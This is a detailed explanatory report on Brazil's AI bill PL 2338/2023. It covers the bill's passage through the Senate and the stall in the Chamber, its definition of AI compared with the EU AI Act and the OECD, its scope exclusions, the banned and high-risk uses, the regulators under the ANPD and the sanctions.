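# Brazil's AI bill, PL 2338/2023: its definition of AI, its risk tiers and its rules for general-purpose models

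## How the bill came about and where it stands

PL 2338/2023 is a bill (*projeto de lei*, or PL) that would be Brazil's first general law on artificial intelligence. The Senate passed it on 10 December 2024, and it has been in the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, since 17 March 2025. It is not yet law. *Governo Lula prioriza regulação da IA e cotas no streaming* (Jornal de Brasília, 19 November 2026) reported that the bill was still waiting for a vote in the Chamber and that President Lula's government had made it a priority for the end of the year.

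Shortly afterwards, the Chamber passed a different technology bill that is easy to confuse with the AI bill. *Câmara aprova PL que permite regulação das big techs no Brasil* (Vilanova, 2026) reported on 3 December that deputies had passed rules to stop large platforms from favouring their own products. That competition bill, PL 4675/2025, now goes to the Senate and does not change the AI bill's status.

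### Through the Senate

In 2022 the Senate set up a commission of jurists to draft a text that could replace several pending AI bills. Rodrigo Pacheco, then the Senate's president, introduced a bill based on the commission's work in May 2023. That August, at his request, the Senate created a temporary committee to examine it alongside the competing bills. Eduardo Gomes, a senator for Tocantins, was the committee's rapporteur, the member who writes the opinion on a bill and in practice redrafts it. He recounts the bill's introduction and the committee's creation in a committee report of June 2024.

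Gomes redrafted the bill many times. The committee was due to vote on 9 July 2024 but postponed the vote that day, when Senator Marcos Rogério also filed requests for delay. The news site Brasil de Fato blamed the postponement on lobbying by technology companies and the National Confederation of Industry (CNI), and on resistance from the right. New drafts followed on 28 November, 3 December and 5 December. By then senators had filed 198 amendments, and Gomes's consolidated text became number 199. In the 5 December draft, Gomes accepted in full one more amendment than he had two days earlier, number 157 from Marcos Rogério. The committee approved this draft the same day, after what Brasil de Fato (2024) described as a deal between the party blocs. At some point during these negotiations, online platforms' systems were removed from the high-risk list.

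The Senate floor changed only some wording in Article 44. Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), the official record of the bill's passage, lists 45 further amendments. Of these, 14 were withdrawn by their author, and Gomes recommended rejecting the rest. The vote on 10 December was symbolic (the chair declared the result without a roll call), but four senators had their opposition recorded: Cleitinho, Eduardo Girão, Hamilton Mourão and Magno Malta. Seven other AI bills were archived the same day. One of them, PL 21/2020, was a short statement of principles that the Chamber had passed in 2021. The bill now before the Chamber is far more detailed.

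The version the senators approved (the Senate text) also differs a good deal from the bill Pacheco filed, including in its definition of AI.

### In the Chamber

The Chamber gave the bill to a special committee chaired by Luísa Canziani, with Aguinaldo Ribeiro, a deputy for Paraíba, as rapporteur. On 27 May 2025 they presented a work plan with three stages: hearings until September, drafting Ribeiro's report, and debate followed by a committee vote (Câmara dos Deputados, *Plano de Trabalho*, 2025). The hearings ran on schedule, and Data Privacy Brasil (2025), a research and advocacy organisation, counted twelve between 20 May and 30 September.

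The bill has stalled at the second stage. On 9 June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out a vote that week. According to Lins (2026), in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, Motta said that Ribeiro had not finished the report, that the floor agenda was blocked (overdue bills to which Brazil's president has given urgency stop the Chamber from voting on most others), and that the deputies still had to talk to the Senate. In July Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that the vote would wait until after the October elections. There has been no public sign of a finished Chamber draft since, so the Senate text remains the only version that either house has approved. Ribeiro's report will also have to deal with the related bills attached to this one. Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro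 de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026) counted 37 of them on 1 October.

The procedure after a Chamber vote helps explain Motta's third ground. If the Chamber approves the Senate text unchanged, the bill goes straight to the president. If the Chamber amends it, the bill returns to the Senate, which can accept or reject the changes but cannot write new ones. Senators who dislike a Chamber rewrite could therefore restore much of their own text, so it is easier to settle disagreements before the vote. Once the bill reaches the president, the president has 15 working days to sign it or veto all or part of it. Congress can override a veto by an absolute majority in each house.

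The Chamber elected in October takes office on 1 February 2027. Under the Chamber's standing rules, most unfinished bills are archived when a legislature ends, but this bill is exempt because it came from the Senate. Its special committee will still lapse, so if the bill has not reached the floor by then, it may need a new committee and perhaps a new rapporteur.

### Why the vote slipped

Behind the procedural reasons lies a disagreement about how much regulation Brazil should have, and about who should pay for training data.

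Industry has pressed for a lighter law since the Senate stage, when Brasil de Fato named CNI, Google and Meta among those resisting the bill. Not all of industry opposes having a law. In a study of the Senate text, the industry federation of Minas Gerais asked for clear rules that promote innovation without giving up safety or fundamental rights (FIEMG, 2025). Employers also wanted a role in regulation, and the Senado Federal committee report of December 2024 describes an amendment that would have given business confederations three seats in the regulatory system.

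The government wants the bill passed and has sent Congress a companion bill. Artists and news publishers want to keep the part of the Senate text that would make AI developers pay for protected works. That part is in doubt. In July 2026, the copyright committee of the Brazilian bar institute considered the possibility that the Chamber would strike the whole section, Articles 62 to 66, in IAB's *Indicação 76/2026* (2026). Digital-rights groups mostly support the bill and want it tightened. Data Privacy Brasil (2025) sent the special committee's advisers proposed wording for much of the text, including the chapter on the regulators.

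Leitão (2026) offers a more political explanation in *Após agro, Bíblia e bala, Congresso ganha a bancada das big techs*, a newspaper column of 23 November. It describes an organised group of deputies aligned with the platforms who had delayed both the AI bill and the competition bill. The best-known of them, Nikolas Ferreira, bases his case on freedom of expression. But the episodes the column recounts in detail (a social-media campaign, a visit to the party leaders' meeting and a video celebrating the postponement) all concern the competition bill. That bill passed within a fortnight, so if the same group is holding up the AI bill, it has shown only that it can delay a vote.

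### Regulation by risk, and who carries the duties

The Senate text regulates AI by degree of risk. It prohibits a short list of uses, which it calls excessive risk. A longer list of high-risk uses remains lawful but carries extra duties, such as an algorithmic impact assessment (a documented analysis of the system's effects on fundamental rights), and the people affected get extra rights. Everything else faces much lighter rules. A company can determine a system's risk level through a preliminary assessment, a simplified self-assessment before release or use. General-purpose and generative models also have some rules of their own.

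The duties depend on what a company or public body does with a system. A developer builds it, a distributor makes it available to others, and a deployer (*aplicador* in Portuguese) uses it in its own name. For a program that scores loan applicants, the developer is the software firm that wrote it, a distributor is a reseller that offers it to banks, and the deployer is the bank that uses it to decide on loans. A bank that writes its own program is both developer and deployer, and has both sets of duties.

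### The regulators, and the government's second bill

The Senate text makes the ANPD, Brazil's data protection authority, the coordinator of a national system of AI regulation and governance (SIA) instead of creating a new AI regulator. Existing sector regulators would keep their own fields, so the loan program would presumably fall to the Central Bank. The ANPD would issue general rules and supervise every activity that has no specialised regulator. The SIA would also include a standing council for cooperation between regulators and a committee of experts and scientists.

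This arrangement is open to constitutional challenge. In Brazil only the president may propose laws that create executive bodies or give them new tasks, but a senator introduced PL 2338/2023. The Supreme Court has long held that a president's signature does not cure such a defect, so a court could strike down the chapter on the regulators even after the president had signed the bill. In response, the government sent Congress its own bill on 8 December 2025, which became PL 6237/2025. CGI.br (2026), the technical note of the committee that steers Brazil's internet governance, says the government did this to avoid the defect. The ministers' covering letter is less direct, citing the executive's need to organise itself for the tasks that PL 2338/2023 will bring.

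The Senate text makes the ANPD the competent authority, but the highest body in the government's bill, as CGI.br points out, is a new Brazilian Council for Artificial Intelligence (CBIA). *Indicação nº 121/2025* (Marques Junior, 2025) reproduces the bill's full text. The council consists of the heads of up to five ministries and of the ANPD. It approves the strategic guidelines that the ANPD and the sector regulators must carry out. It can also require them to open a review of the list of high-risk uses, but the regulators decide whether to add a use.

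The ANPD still keeps substantial powers. It would write the binding general rules on what companies must disclose about their use of AI, how to carry out an algorithmic impact assessment and how to report serious incidents. In sectors without a regulator, it would have full power to make rules, inspect and punish. The ANPD and the sector regulators could order audits of high-risk systems, move a system into a different risk class or demand an impact assessment. Before adding a new high-risk use, they would have to analyse the regulation's likely effects, hear the industries and groups concerned and consult the rest of the SIA. They would also have to provide a transition period.

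Under the bill, the regulator, the ANPD, would have wide legal powers but would work under guidelines from a council on which ministers hold most of the seats. This design appeals to those who want AI policy tied to industrial policy, but it is a concern for anyone worried about government departments using high-risk AI, since ministers would be setting guidelines for the body that monitors those departments. The bill's provisions for monitoring public bodies are fairly weak. When a public body develops or uses a high-risk system, the ANPD may ask about the training data and issue recommendations and technical notes.

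PL 6237/2025, the government's bill, cannot work without PL 2338/2023. Its fourteen articles grant the power to punish breaches but set no fines and almost no duties for companies, and they refer to obligations "in this law" that appear only in PL 2338/2023. The government's bill also uses the terms "models and applications" and "adopters", while the Senate text uses systems and deployers. Congress could merge the two bills or pass them separately, but somebody will have to reconcile them first.

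### Sanctions and dates

Under the Senate text, the maximum fine is R$50 million per infraction, about €8 million at the November 2026 exchange rate. A private company's fine is also limited to 2% of its group's revenue in Brazil in the previous financial year, excluding taxes. The other sanctions may matter more to a large foreign developer. Regulators could partly or fully suspend the development, supply or operation of a system, and could prohibit a company from processing certain databases. The milder sanctions are a warning, publication of the infraction and exclusion from regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials where companies test products under relaxed rules.

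Most of the law would take effect 730 days after publication, but the bans, and the rules on general-purpose AI, generative AI and copyright, would take effect after 180 days. If the president signed the bill in January 2027, the bans would apply from about July 2027 and the high-risk duties from January 2029.

### The EU AI Act

Like Brazil's bill, the EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, regulates AI by risk. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. It prohibits some practices, imposes detailed requirements on high-risk systems, requires transparency about chatbots and synthetic content, and leaves most other systems alone. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models and places more duties on those that pose systemic risk. National authorities enforce most of the Act, while the European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. Its fines are far higher than Brazil's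 would be, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for a prohibited practice. The bans have applied since February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models since August 2025. The high-risk rules were due in August 2026, but EU amendments that year delayed them until 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law. Even so, Europe's high-risk rules would start before Brazil's.

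## What the bill counts as an AI system

The bill does not cover software that fails to meet its definition of an AI system, whatever harm that software does. The definition is in Article 4, I, of the revised text that Senado Federal (2024) attached to the bill's record nine days after the vote. It describes a machine-based system that works with differing degrees of autonomy towards explicit or implicit objectives. The system infers from the data or information it receives how to produce results, in particular predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. These results may influence a virtual, physical or real environment.

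Most of these elements exclude very little. "Machine-based" covers anything that runs on a computer. The bill sets no minimum for autonomy, so the definition covers a tool that only suggests a diagnosis to a doctor as well as one that acts alone. An objective is explicit when a programmer writes it down (for example, minimise loan defaults) and implicit when the system learns it from examples. The list of results is open-ended, and almost any result that somebody acts on influences an environment.

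Inference is nearly the only feature that separates AI systems from other software under the bill. A system infers when it works out from data how to get from input to output, whereas an ordinary program follows steps that a programmer wrote out in full. The definition depends on how a system works and sets no capability threshold, so a statistical model with twelve coefficients and the most powerful language model are both AI systems. The bill addresses the difference between them in its separate rules on high-risk uses and general-purpose models.

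### The 2023 bill, the OECD and the EU

The original definition, in *Brazil Federal Senate Bill of Law No. 2338, of 2023* (Pacheco, 2023), covered only systems that used machine learning or "logic and knowledge representation", meaning facts and rules that people encode for a computer to reason with. It listed predictions, recommendations and decisions as outputs, but not content, so it may not have covered image generators.

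The Senate dropped the list of techniques from the definition and added "content" to the list of outputs. The resulting definition is close to the one the OECD adopted in November 2023, and Article 3(1) of the EU AI Act uses much the same wording.

| Element | 2023 bill | Senate text | OECD | EU AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Techniques | Machine learning; logic and knowledge representation | None named | None named | None in the article; a recital names both groups |
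| Autonomy | Differing degrees | Differing degrees | Varies between systems | Varying levels |
| Adaptiveness after deployment | Absent | Absent | Varies between systems | A system "may" have it |
| Basis of inference | Input data from machines or humans | Data or information received | Input received | Input received |
| Outputs | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | The same, plus content | As in the Senate text | As in the Senate text |
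| Environment | Virtual or real | Virtual, physical or real | Physical or virtual | Physical or virtual |

Adaptiveness is a system's ability to keep changing through use after release. Under the EU definition, a system "may" be adaptive, so a model that stays fixed after release still counts as an AI system. The European Commission confirmed this reading in its February 2025 guidelines on the definition. The Senate text therefore covers the same systems even though it leaves the word out. Its extra word "real", which looks like a leftover from 2023, doesn't change what is covered either.

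The difference that could change the outcome of a case is in Recital 12 of the EU AI Act, part of its explanatory preamble, rather than in the Act's definition. The recital links inference to learning, reasoning or modelling that goes beyond basic data processing, and it excludes systems that only execute rules defined solely by people. Brazilian statutes have no such preamble, so a Brazilian judge would have to derive the same limits from the word "infers".

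### Four examples

Neither Brazil nor the EU would call a spreadsheet formula that multiplies a price by a tax rate AI, because a person wrote the rule and the computer applies it. The Commission also lists standard spreadsheet software as outside the definition. The spreadsheet's forecasting function is harder to classify because it fits a line to past sales and extends it to next month, which is literally inferring from data how to produce a prediction. The Commission's guidelines exclude simple forecasts from past data, but the Senate text has no equivalent exception.

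A simple program might grant a welfare benefit if a household's income per person is below a set line and its children attend school, using only rules that officials wrote by hand. In the EU, this program falls under the exclusion in Recital 12. But the Commission counts expert systems that reason from encoded knowledge, such as early programs for medical diagnosis, so a large rule base with an engine that chains rules together could be AI. In Brazil, the simple program probably fails the inference test too, but the drafting history leaves some doubt because the Senate text dropped an express exclusion found in PL 21/2020, the Chamber's earlier AI bill. That bill excluded automation that followed only predefined programming parameters and could not learn to perceive and interpret its surroundings (copy from Câmara dos Deputados, 2023).

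Whether software counts as AI affects the rights of people claiming public assistance. The Senate text lists deciding who is eligible as a high-risk use, so if the software that does this is AI, a rejected claimant can demand an explanation and a human review. If it is not AI, the claimant must rely on Brazil's data protection law, which gives a right to a review of fully automated decisions but does not require a person to carry it out. The protections differ even though a badly written rule can wrongly reject as many people as a badly trained model.

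A credit score based on logistic regression is where Brazil and the EU may really part. The model estimates the probability p that an applicant will default:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ))

Each x is a fact about the applicant, such as income or past missed payments, and each b is a weight that the software estimates from the lender's past loans. The software therefore infers from data how to produce a prediction, so the Senate text covers it on a plain reading. But the Commission's guidelines list logistic regression among the established optimisation methods that fall outside the EU definition, on the ground that they do not go beyond basic data processing. This is hard to reconcile with the Act's own list of high-risk uses, which includes credit scoring, where lenders have used logistic regression for decades. The passage could be read as excluding only regression that serves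 as an aid to optimisation, but the guidelines are not clear on this. They are also not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on how to interpret the definition.

A credit score that counts as AI under the bill is not automatically high risk. Senator Pacheco's original bill listed credit ratings as high risk, but the version the Senate passed does not name them, so their classification depends on whether credit is an essential service.

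A chatbot built on a language model is an AI system under the Senate text, the OECD definition and the EU AI Act. But a chatbot that only follows a script, such as a bank's menu bot that matches typed numbers to prewritten answers, is not an AI system, and neither is a spreadsheet formula.

### Who would settle a borderline case

The EU AI Act requires the Commission to publish guidelines on the definition, but the Senate text gives no Brazilian body that specific task. The ANPD comes closest, through its general rules under Article 46. Marques Junior notes that the ANPD has since become a regulatory agency. A sector regulator could also act first. For example, the Central Bank might rule on credit scores before the ANPD had addressed logistic regression.

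Under Article 16, a developer or deployer that thinks its system is not high risk can petition the sector regulator and attach its preliminary assessment. Regulators can also publish lists of uses that are not high risk. Neither procedure decides whether a system counts as AI, but for most companies a ruling that their system is not high risk would be nearly as useful. A person who disagreed could go to court, and the courts would make the final decision on the definition.

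The Chamber of Deputies could still rewrite this definition of AI systems. Its work plan put the definition on the agenda of the special committee's first hearing, but the committee has published no wording of its own.

### Whether the definition is too broad

The objection to the definition is that it covers statistical methods that banks, insurers and shops used long before anyone called them AI. EU governments had the same worry about the Commission's first draft of the EU AI Act, from 2021, which listed statistical approaches and search and optimisation methods alongside machine learning, and they narrowed the definition during the negotiations. PL 21/2020 had contained almost the same list. In Brazil, IAB's *Parecer*, the bar institute's opinion on the bill, warned Congress against legislating on something it does not understand and against blocking innovation with too many rules. The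 warning was about AI regulation in general, but it clearly applies to a definition that covers a sales forecast.

Supporters of a broad definition can reply that the duties depend on how a system is used. A shop's sales forecast may be AI, but it is not high risk, so the shop needs no impact assessment. This reply is stronger than it was in 2023, when the bill required a preliminary assessment of every AI system before release. In *Complementação de Voto*, his committee opinion of 3 December 2024, Gomes explained that the assessment had changed from an obligation to a good practice for the sake of economic freedom.

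Some of the bill's provisions apply at every level of risk. People affected by any AI system have the right to know that they are interacting with one, the right to privacy and the right to have unlawful discriminatory bias corrected. Developers, distributors and deployers must also keep their systems secure. These rules add little to existing law for a forecast that no customer sees. They would affect a small company with an automated help desk more, although much of the extra work might be displaying a standard icon on a screen.

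If Brazil narrowed the definition by copying the Commission's treatment of logistic regression, a lender could escape the law by choosing an older method, even if its decisions were just as opaque to the applicant.

### What Article 1 leaves out

A system that meets the definition can still fall outside the law, because Article 1 has four exclusions. DataGuidance's *Brazil*, which summarizes the committee report of 28 November 2024, lists two of them, for private use and for research and testing, among the amendments accepted in the report.

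The private-use exclusion covers a system that a person uses for an exclusively private and non-economic purpose. Someone who plans a holiday with a chatbot has no duties as a deployer, but the exclusion does not cover a freelancer who writes invoices with it. The drafting is loose. Because the law "does not apply to the AI system" in these cases, a literal reading would also exempt the company that sells the chatbot, at least for private uses. The 2023 bill avoided this problem by excluding personal users from its definition of an operator, and the EU AI Act similarly exempts only the person using the system. A court would probably read the Senate text the same way, because the seller's own purpose is economic.

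The defence exclusion covers only systems developed and used solely for national defence. A drone's vision software would lose the exclusion once a police force bought the same product. The EU exclusion is wider because it also covers national security. In its proposals on the bill's scope, Data Privacy Brasil accepted that defence AI should have its own legal regime. The exclusion is hard to reconcile with the bill's ban on autonomous weapons.

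The bill does not cover research, testing and development until a system goes on the market or into service. Consumer, data protection, environmental and copyright law still apply, and a late amendment made clear that they apply to all of these activities. Tests under real conditions must also comply with the bill. For example, a hospital is exempt while it tests a diagnostic model on archived scans but must comply once it tests the model on patients.

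The last exclusion covers services that only store or transport data for AI systems, such as a cloud archive or a network operator. It does not mention computing power, so a data centre operator that rents out chips for training would instead have to argue that it is not a developer, distributor or deployer, which it could often do. The EU AI Act has no matching exclusion.

### A model used only inside the company that built it

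The bill does not apply while a company in Brazil is training and testing a model. If only the company's own staff then use the model, whether the bill applies depends on the meaning of "put into service", which the Senate text does not define. It defines only placing on the market, as first making a system available to users, whether paid or free. The EU AI Act defines both terms, and its definition of putting into service includes supplying a system for one's own use.

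Parts of the Brazilian text support the same reading. The company is plainly a deployer, since it uses the system for its own benefit. Article 12 also recommends the preliminary assessment before a system's "employment or use", not just before it reaches the market. But the bill defines a developer as someone who builds a system to market it or to apply it in a service they provide, and a company that builds a purely internal tool may be doing neither.

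Ordinary business use should probably end the exclusion. A company that screens job applicants with its model is no longer testing it, and recruitment is a high-risk use. It is less clear whether the exclusion covers a model that engineers use to build its successor. Because the exclusion covers a system "used in" the research and development of AI systems before release, the company could argue that the model stays exempt for as long as the engineers use it for nothing else.

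Even if the company lost that argument, the bill would require little of it. The main duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk apply before a commercial release, so they would not apply to a company that never releases its model. The company would have to report serious security incidents, but only after its regulator had set a deadline and criteria for severity. The EU's AI Act has a similar gap. Under Recital 97, its duties for general-purpose models do not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. If the company were in California rather than São Paulo, the Brazilian bill would not cover its internal use anyway, because the bill's rules concern AI systems in Brazil.

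### The simplified regimes

Article 1 also provides for lighter rules for open and free standards and formats, unless they are high risk. It does the same to encourage innovation and research in industry, with the aim of building up Brazil's technological autonomy, and for projects of public interest, including those that serve industrial and science policy or address Brazilian problems. The lighter rules take effect only after the regulators in the SIA write them and decide which duties to relax.

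The bill's wording on openness is odd because it refers to standards and formats, which are specifications, such as the one for a type of file, rather than software. The drafters used different words for open-source models in Article 30, which refers to "free and open source licenses" and applies the duties on systemic risk to models under them. A developer who publishes a model's weights therefore cannot be sure of lighter rules. In the EU, by contrast, the AI Act exempts systems under free and open-source licences unless they are high risk, prohibited or subject to its transparency rules.

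Senator Mecias de Jesus tried to bring the bill closer to the EU position with Amendment 174, which would have excluded AI developed specifically for scientific research, as well as open and free formats that were not high risk. Gomes rejected it because he considered the existing research exclusion broad enough. His reason did not address open and free formats.

Only the regime for open standards excludes high-risk systems. Under the regimes for innovation and for projects of public interest, regulators could relax duties for a high-risk system if it served public policy. A ministry's software for deciding who gets a benefit could qualify.

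## Banned uses and high-risk uses

The company that builds or uses an AI system covered by the bill normally decides first whether the system's use is prohibited, high risk or neither. Regulators can overrule that decision.

### Who classifies a system

Under Article 12, a developer, distributor or deployer "may" carry out a preliminary assessment before release or use. In 2024 Senator Mecias de Jesus tried to delete the assessment. Gomes refused because he thought it important for sorting systems by risk, but in the same opinion he changed it from a duty to good practice for everything except general-purpose and generative AI. Companies that do the assessment voluntarily may get a lighter sanction if something later goes wrong, and priority when their systems are checked for conformity with the rules.

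A tool that ranks job applicants is high risk, and must meet the same legal requirements, whether or not anyone has assessed it. But if no one has, the regulator may never learn that the tool exists. Other articles are written as if every company had done an assessment. Article 25 requires developers of high-risk systems to share their assessments with the sector regulator, and Article 23 requires public bodies to publish theirs.

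The ANPD can revise a company's own risk classification, according to the Câmara dos Deputados' *Projeto de Lei sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*, a slide summary of the Senate text. Before reclassifying a system, the ANPD must give notice and hear the company's defence. The ANPD can also order an algorithmic impact assessment if it gives reasons. A sector regulator can ask to see a preliminary assessment or require a company to do one.

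Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA* (2025), a briefing for deputies from a coalition of more than 50 civil-society organisations, asks the Chamber to restore the assessment duty. The coalition argues that this would not hold back innovation, because the bill already exempts research and testing before release. It adds that regulators could waive the assessment for startups and small firms. Those exceptions wouldn't help a large retailer with hundreds of harmless forecasting tools, but Article 12 already lets sector regulators waive the assessment for whole categories of system.

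### The excessive-risk list

Article 13 prohibits the development, deployment and use of AI for seven things:

- inducing people to behave in ways that harm health, safety or other fundamental rights, whether their own or someone else's
- exploiting people's vulnerabilities to the same end
- assessing people's personality, characteristics or past behaviour to estimate their risk of committing crimes or infractions, or of reoffending
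- enabling the production or spread of child sexual abuse material
- ranking people by social behaviour or personality through a "universal" score that public authorities use to decide access to goods, services and public policies, if this is illegitimate or disproportionate
- autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone has activated them
- real-time remote biometric identification in spaces open to the public, with four exceptions

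The bans on manipulation, exploitation, crime prediction and abuse material apply only to systems "with the purpose of" doing these things. A betting company whose algorithm targets compulsive gamblers could say its purpose is revenue. The ban on exploiting vulnerability also mentions a system's "effect", which is hard to reconcile with a requirement of purpose.

The purpose requirement matters most for child sexual abuse material. On 28 November 2024 Gomes announced a ban that would apply regardless of intent, but five days later his new draft made the ban depend on purpose. Coalizão Direitos na Rede objects that the bill now permits tools that can generate such material, as long as they weren't created for it. This overstates the gap a little, because Article 13 also requires developers to take measures against prohibited uses of their systems. The maker of a general image generator would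 therefore have to try to block abuse material, although the generator would remain legal. If the Chamber deleted the purpose requirement, almost any capable image model might count as a prohibited product.

The coalition reads the list of bans as open to additions. But Articles 15 and 16 give regulators a procedure for adding high-risk uses but not bans, so a new ban would presumably need an act of Congress.

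### Crime prediction appears in both lists

Article 14 allows administrative authorities to use AI to predict infractions by profiling individuals, because it classifies this use as high risk rather than banned. But Article 13 bans much the same use. A tax authority that scores taxpayers on their past filings seems to fall under both articles.

A court could treat Article 14 as a special rule for administrative bodies such as tax and customs authorities, and apply the ban to everyone else. But the ban covers infractions as well as crimes and makes no exception for any authority. A court could instead let the ban prevail. Article 14 would then cover only AI that weighs the credibility of evidence and AI that makes predictions without using traits or past behaviour, though it is hard to think of a personal profile that uses neither.

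Read literally, the ban even covers a bank's fraud detection, which uses a customer's past transactions to estimate whether a crime is likely. A court would probably try to avoid that result.

The entry in Article 14 closely resembles one in the European Commission's 2021 draft of the EU AI Act, which treated crime prediction by police as high risk. EU legislators later banned predictions about individuals based solely on profiling or personality traits. The Senate text has both a ban and the older entry, but its ban omits the word "solely". Coalizão Direitos na Rede wants to resolve the conflict by deleting the Article 14 entry. It cites ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS, an American program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, as evidence that such tools reinforce racism. Deleting the entry would remove the contradiction but might leave a tax authority with no lawful way to score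 returns for fraud. Adding "solely" to the ban would be a smaller fix.

### Autonomous weapons and the defence exclusion

The bill bans autonomous weapons, but it doesn't apply to systems developed and used solely for national defence. The ban still covers a police drone that chooses and fires on targets by itself, or a private security firm's automated gun. It would also cover a military weapon once soldiers used it for ordinary policing. But it doesn't cover the armed forces' purely military systems, and the armed forces are the most likely users of such weapons. The ban may also cover weapons that a Brazilian manufacturer sells to a foreign army, depending on whether "national defence" means only Brazil's.

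### Face recognition in public

The ban on real-time biometric identification has exceptions for:

- gathering evidence in a criminal case, if a judge has authorised it in advance, there are reasonable signs that the suspect took part, no other means of proof is available and the offence is not a minor one
- finding victims of crime or missing people, or responding to a grave and imminent threat to life or physical integrity
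- catching someone in the act of a crime punishable by more than two years in prison, with immediate notice to a judge
- recapturing fugitives and carrying out arrest warrants and other restrictive measures ordered by a court

Only the exception for evidence requires a judge to approve the technology's use beforehand. The exception for warrants is the widest in practice. To find people with outstanding warrants, police must compare every passer-by's face with a list, so a city could argue for scanning its streets all the time. But Article 13 requires any such use to be strictly necessary and proportionate, and a public official must review the algorithm's inference.

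Mecias de Jesus proposed dropping the ban entirely. Gomes refused, arguing that these systems produce false matches, especially for groups that are already marginalised. Coalizão Direitos na Rede uses the same evidence against the exceptions and cites Brazilian cases, including that of a man whom police wrongly detained in a football stadium. The coalition argues that the exceptions legalise most of what Brazilian police already do with these systems, and that the bill sets no risk level or governance rules for the excepted uses. Article 23 partly addresses this by requiring an algorithmic impact assessment before public bodies use biometric identification.

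The case for the exceptions is that cameras can find a kidnapped child or a dangerous fugitive whom officers would miss. The strength of that case depends on the error rate and on how many people the system scans. If 100,000 people pass through a station in a day, five of them have warrants, and the system wrongly matches one innocent person in a thousand, it will flag about 100 innocent people. Even if it also finds all five people with warrants, about 95% of its alerts will be wrong. A careful check by an officer could catch most of these errors before anyone is detained, but that check would then be the main safeguard.

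The coalition's wording would delete the exceptions but limit the ban to public security. The Senate's ban has no such limit and appears to cover a supermarket that identifies its shoppers. Senator Mara Gabrilli had asked for an exception for monitoring patients, but the text does not include it.

### The high-risk list

Article 14 has twelve entries, which fall into five groups:

- **Work and education:** recruiting and screening candidates, promotion, dismissal and monitoring of performance; selecting students, assessing their progress and monitoring them
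- **Essential services:** deciding who can have a public or private service that counts as essential, and setting priorities among emergency calls
- **Physical safety:** safety devices in infrastructure such as traffic control, water and electricity; autonomous vehicles in public spaces; help with medical diagnosis and procedures
- **Courts, police and borders:** helping judges to establish facts and apply the law; police searches of large datasets for behavioural patterns; administrative investigations; decisions on who may enter the country
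- **Emotion recognition:** biometric systems that infer a person's emotions, wherever someone uses them

Many entries on the high-risk list have conditions. Autonomous vehicles count as high-risk only when they pose a relevant risk to people's physical integrity, and medical tools only when they pose a relevant risk to people's physical and mental integrity. An admissions tool counts only if it is a determining factor in the decision, a limit that Gomes added so that schools could use AI for support and administration. The entry on courts excludes systems that help with administrative tasks. Coalizão Direitos na Rede wants to remove that exception because administrative decisions can also affect access to justice.

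A listed use is not high risk if the AI is an intermediary technology that neither influences nor determines the outcome, or if it performs a narrow procedural task. Software that transcribes a court hearing would probably be exempt, but software that summarises the evidence for a judge probably would not, because the summary influences the decision even if the judge also reads the file. Gomes refused to exempt court systems that work under human supervision because the people supervising may trust the output too much, which is a good reason for caution here.

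Regulators can add a use to the list if it meets at least one of ten criteria in Article 15. These include harm that is difficult to reverse, a significant effect on vulnerable people, opacity that makes supervision difficult and harm to children's development. Gomes dropped large-scale deployment as a criterion, arguing that most AI systems rely on large volumes of data. He confused the amount of data a system uses with the number of people it affects.

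Under Article 16, adding a use to the high-risk list requires public participation and an analysis of the regulation's likely effects. Sector regulators specify which uses in their fields count as high risk, and the ANPD publishes the combined list. Gomes defended an open list by arguing that a fixed one would unfairly favor companies whose equally risky uses were not on it. He also presented his version as less precautionary than Europe's, but Brazil's regulators would have more freedom to add uses than the European Commission, which can add them only within the fields that the EU AI Act already names.

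### Platforms and "information integrity"

Earlier drafts also listed AI systems in internet applications, such as those that recommend or moderate posts on social networks. Gomes removed this entry on 3 December 2024 because he found it too generic and feared it would harm freedom of expression. In the same draft, he kept risk to "information integrity", freedom of expression, the democratic process and political pluralism as a criterion for adding high-risk uses. He cited the United Nations, UNESCO and the G20 in support of this criterion, but removed it two days later.

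Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2024), the transcript of the committee's final session, records the dispute. Humberto Costa said the issue was the production of information by AI, not the spread of fake news, and argued that someone who asks an AI system for an article should get accurate information. Later in the session, Marcos Rogério asked who would have the power to decide which information was reliable, and warned of a "ministry of truth". The two senators were largely talking about different things, and the criterion was broad enough to cover both. It would not have let a regulator delete a post, but Rogério's worry had some basis, because a platform that had to show how it reduced risks to information integrity would have had some reason to remove disputed posts.

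Gomes also added Article 77, based on an amendment by Marcos Rogério (2024). The amendment leaves to separate legislation any rules on the circulation of online content that may affect freedom of expression, including rules on using AI to moderate and recommend content. Regulators therefore could not easily bring recommendation systems back through Article 15, even by citing harm to children. Senator Randolfe Rodrigues promised to reopen the matter on the Senate floor, but according to Senado Federal, party leaders withdrew every request for a separate vote.

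Coalizão Direitos na Rede has proposed a narrower entry to the Chamber, which would cover large-scale automated recommendation only where it aims to maximise the time people spend on a service and poses relevant risks to fundamental rights. The coalition points to evidence that moderation tools work less well in some languages and may discriminate. The proposed wording partly answers Gomes's objection about vagueness, but the Chamber would also have to amend Article 77. The EU also leaves recommendation systems off its high-risk list, although its Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of theirs.

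### What high risk entails

People affected by a high-risk system have a right to an explanation of its decision, recommendation or prediction. The explanation must be free, in plain language and given within a reasonable time, but companies can protect trade secrets. People can also contest the result and have a human review it, though the right to human review depends on the context, the risk and the state of the technology. Companies must also put the system in the charge of people who can understand it and intervene. If they prove that this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, they must find an effective alternative.

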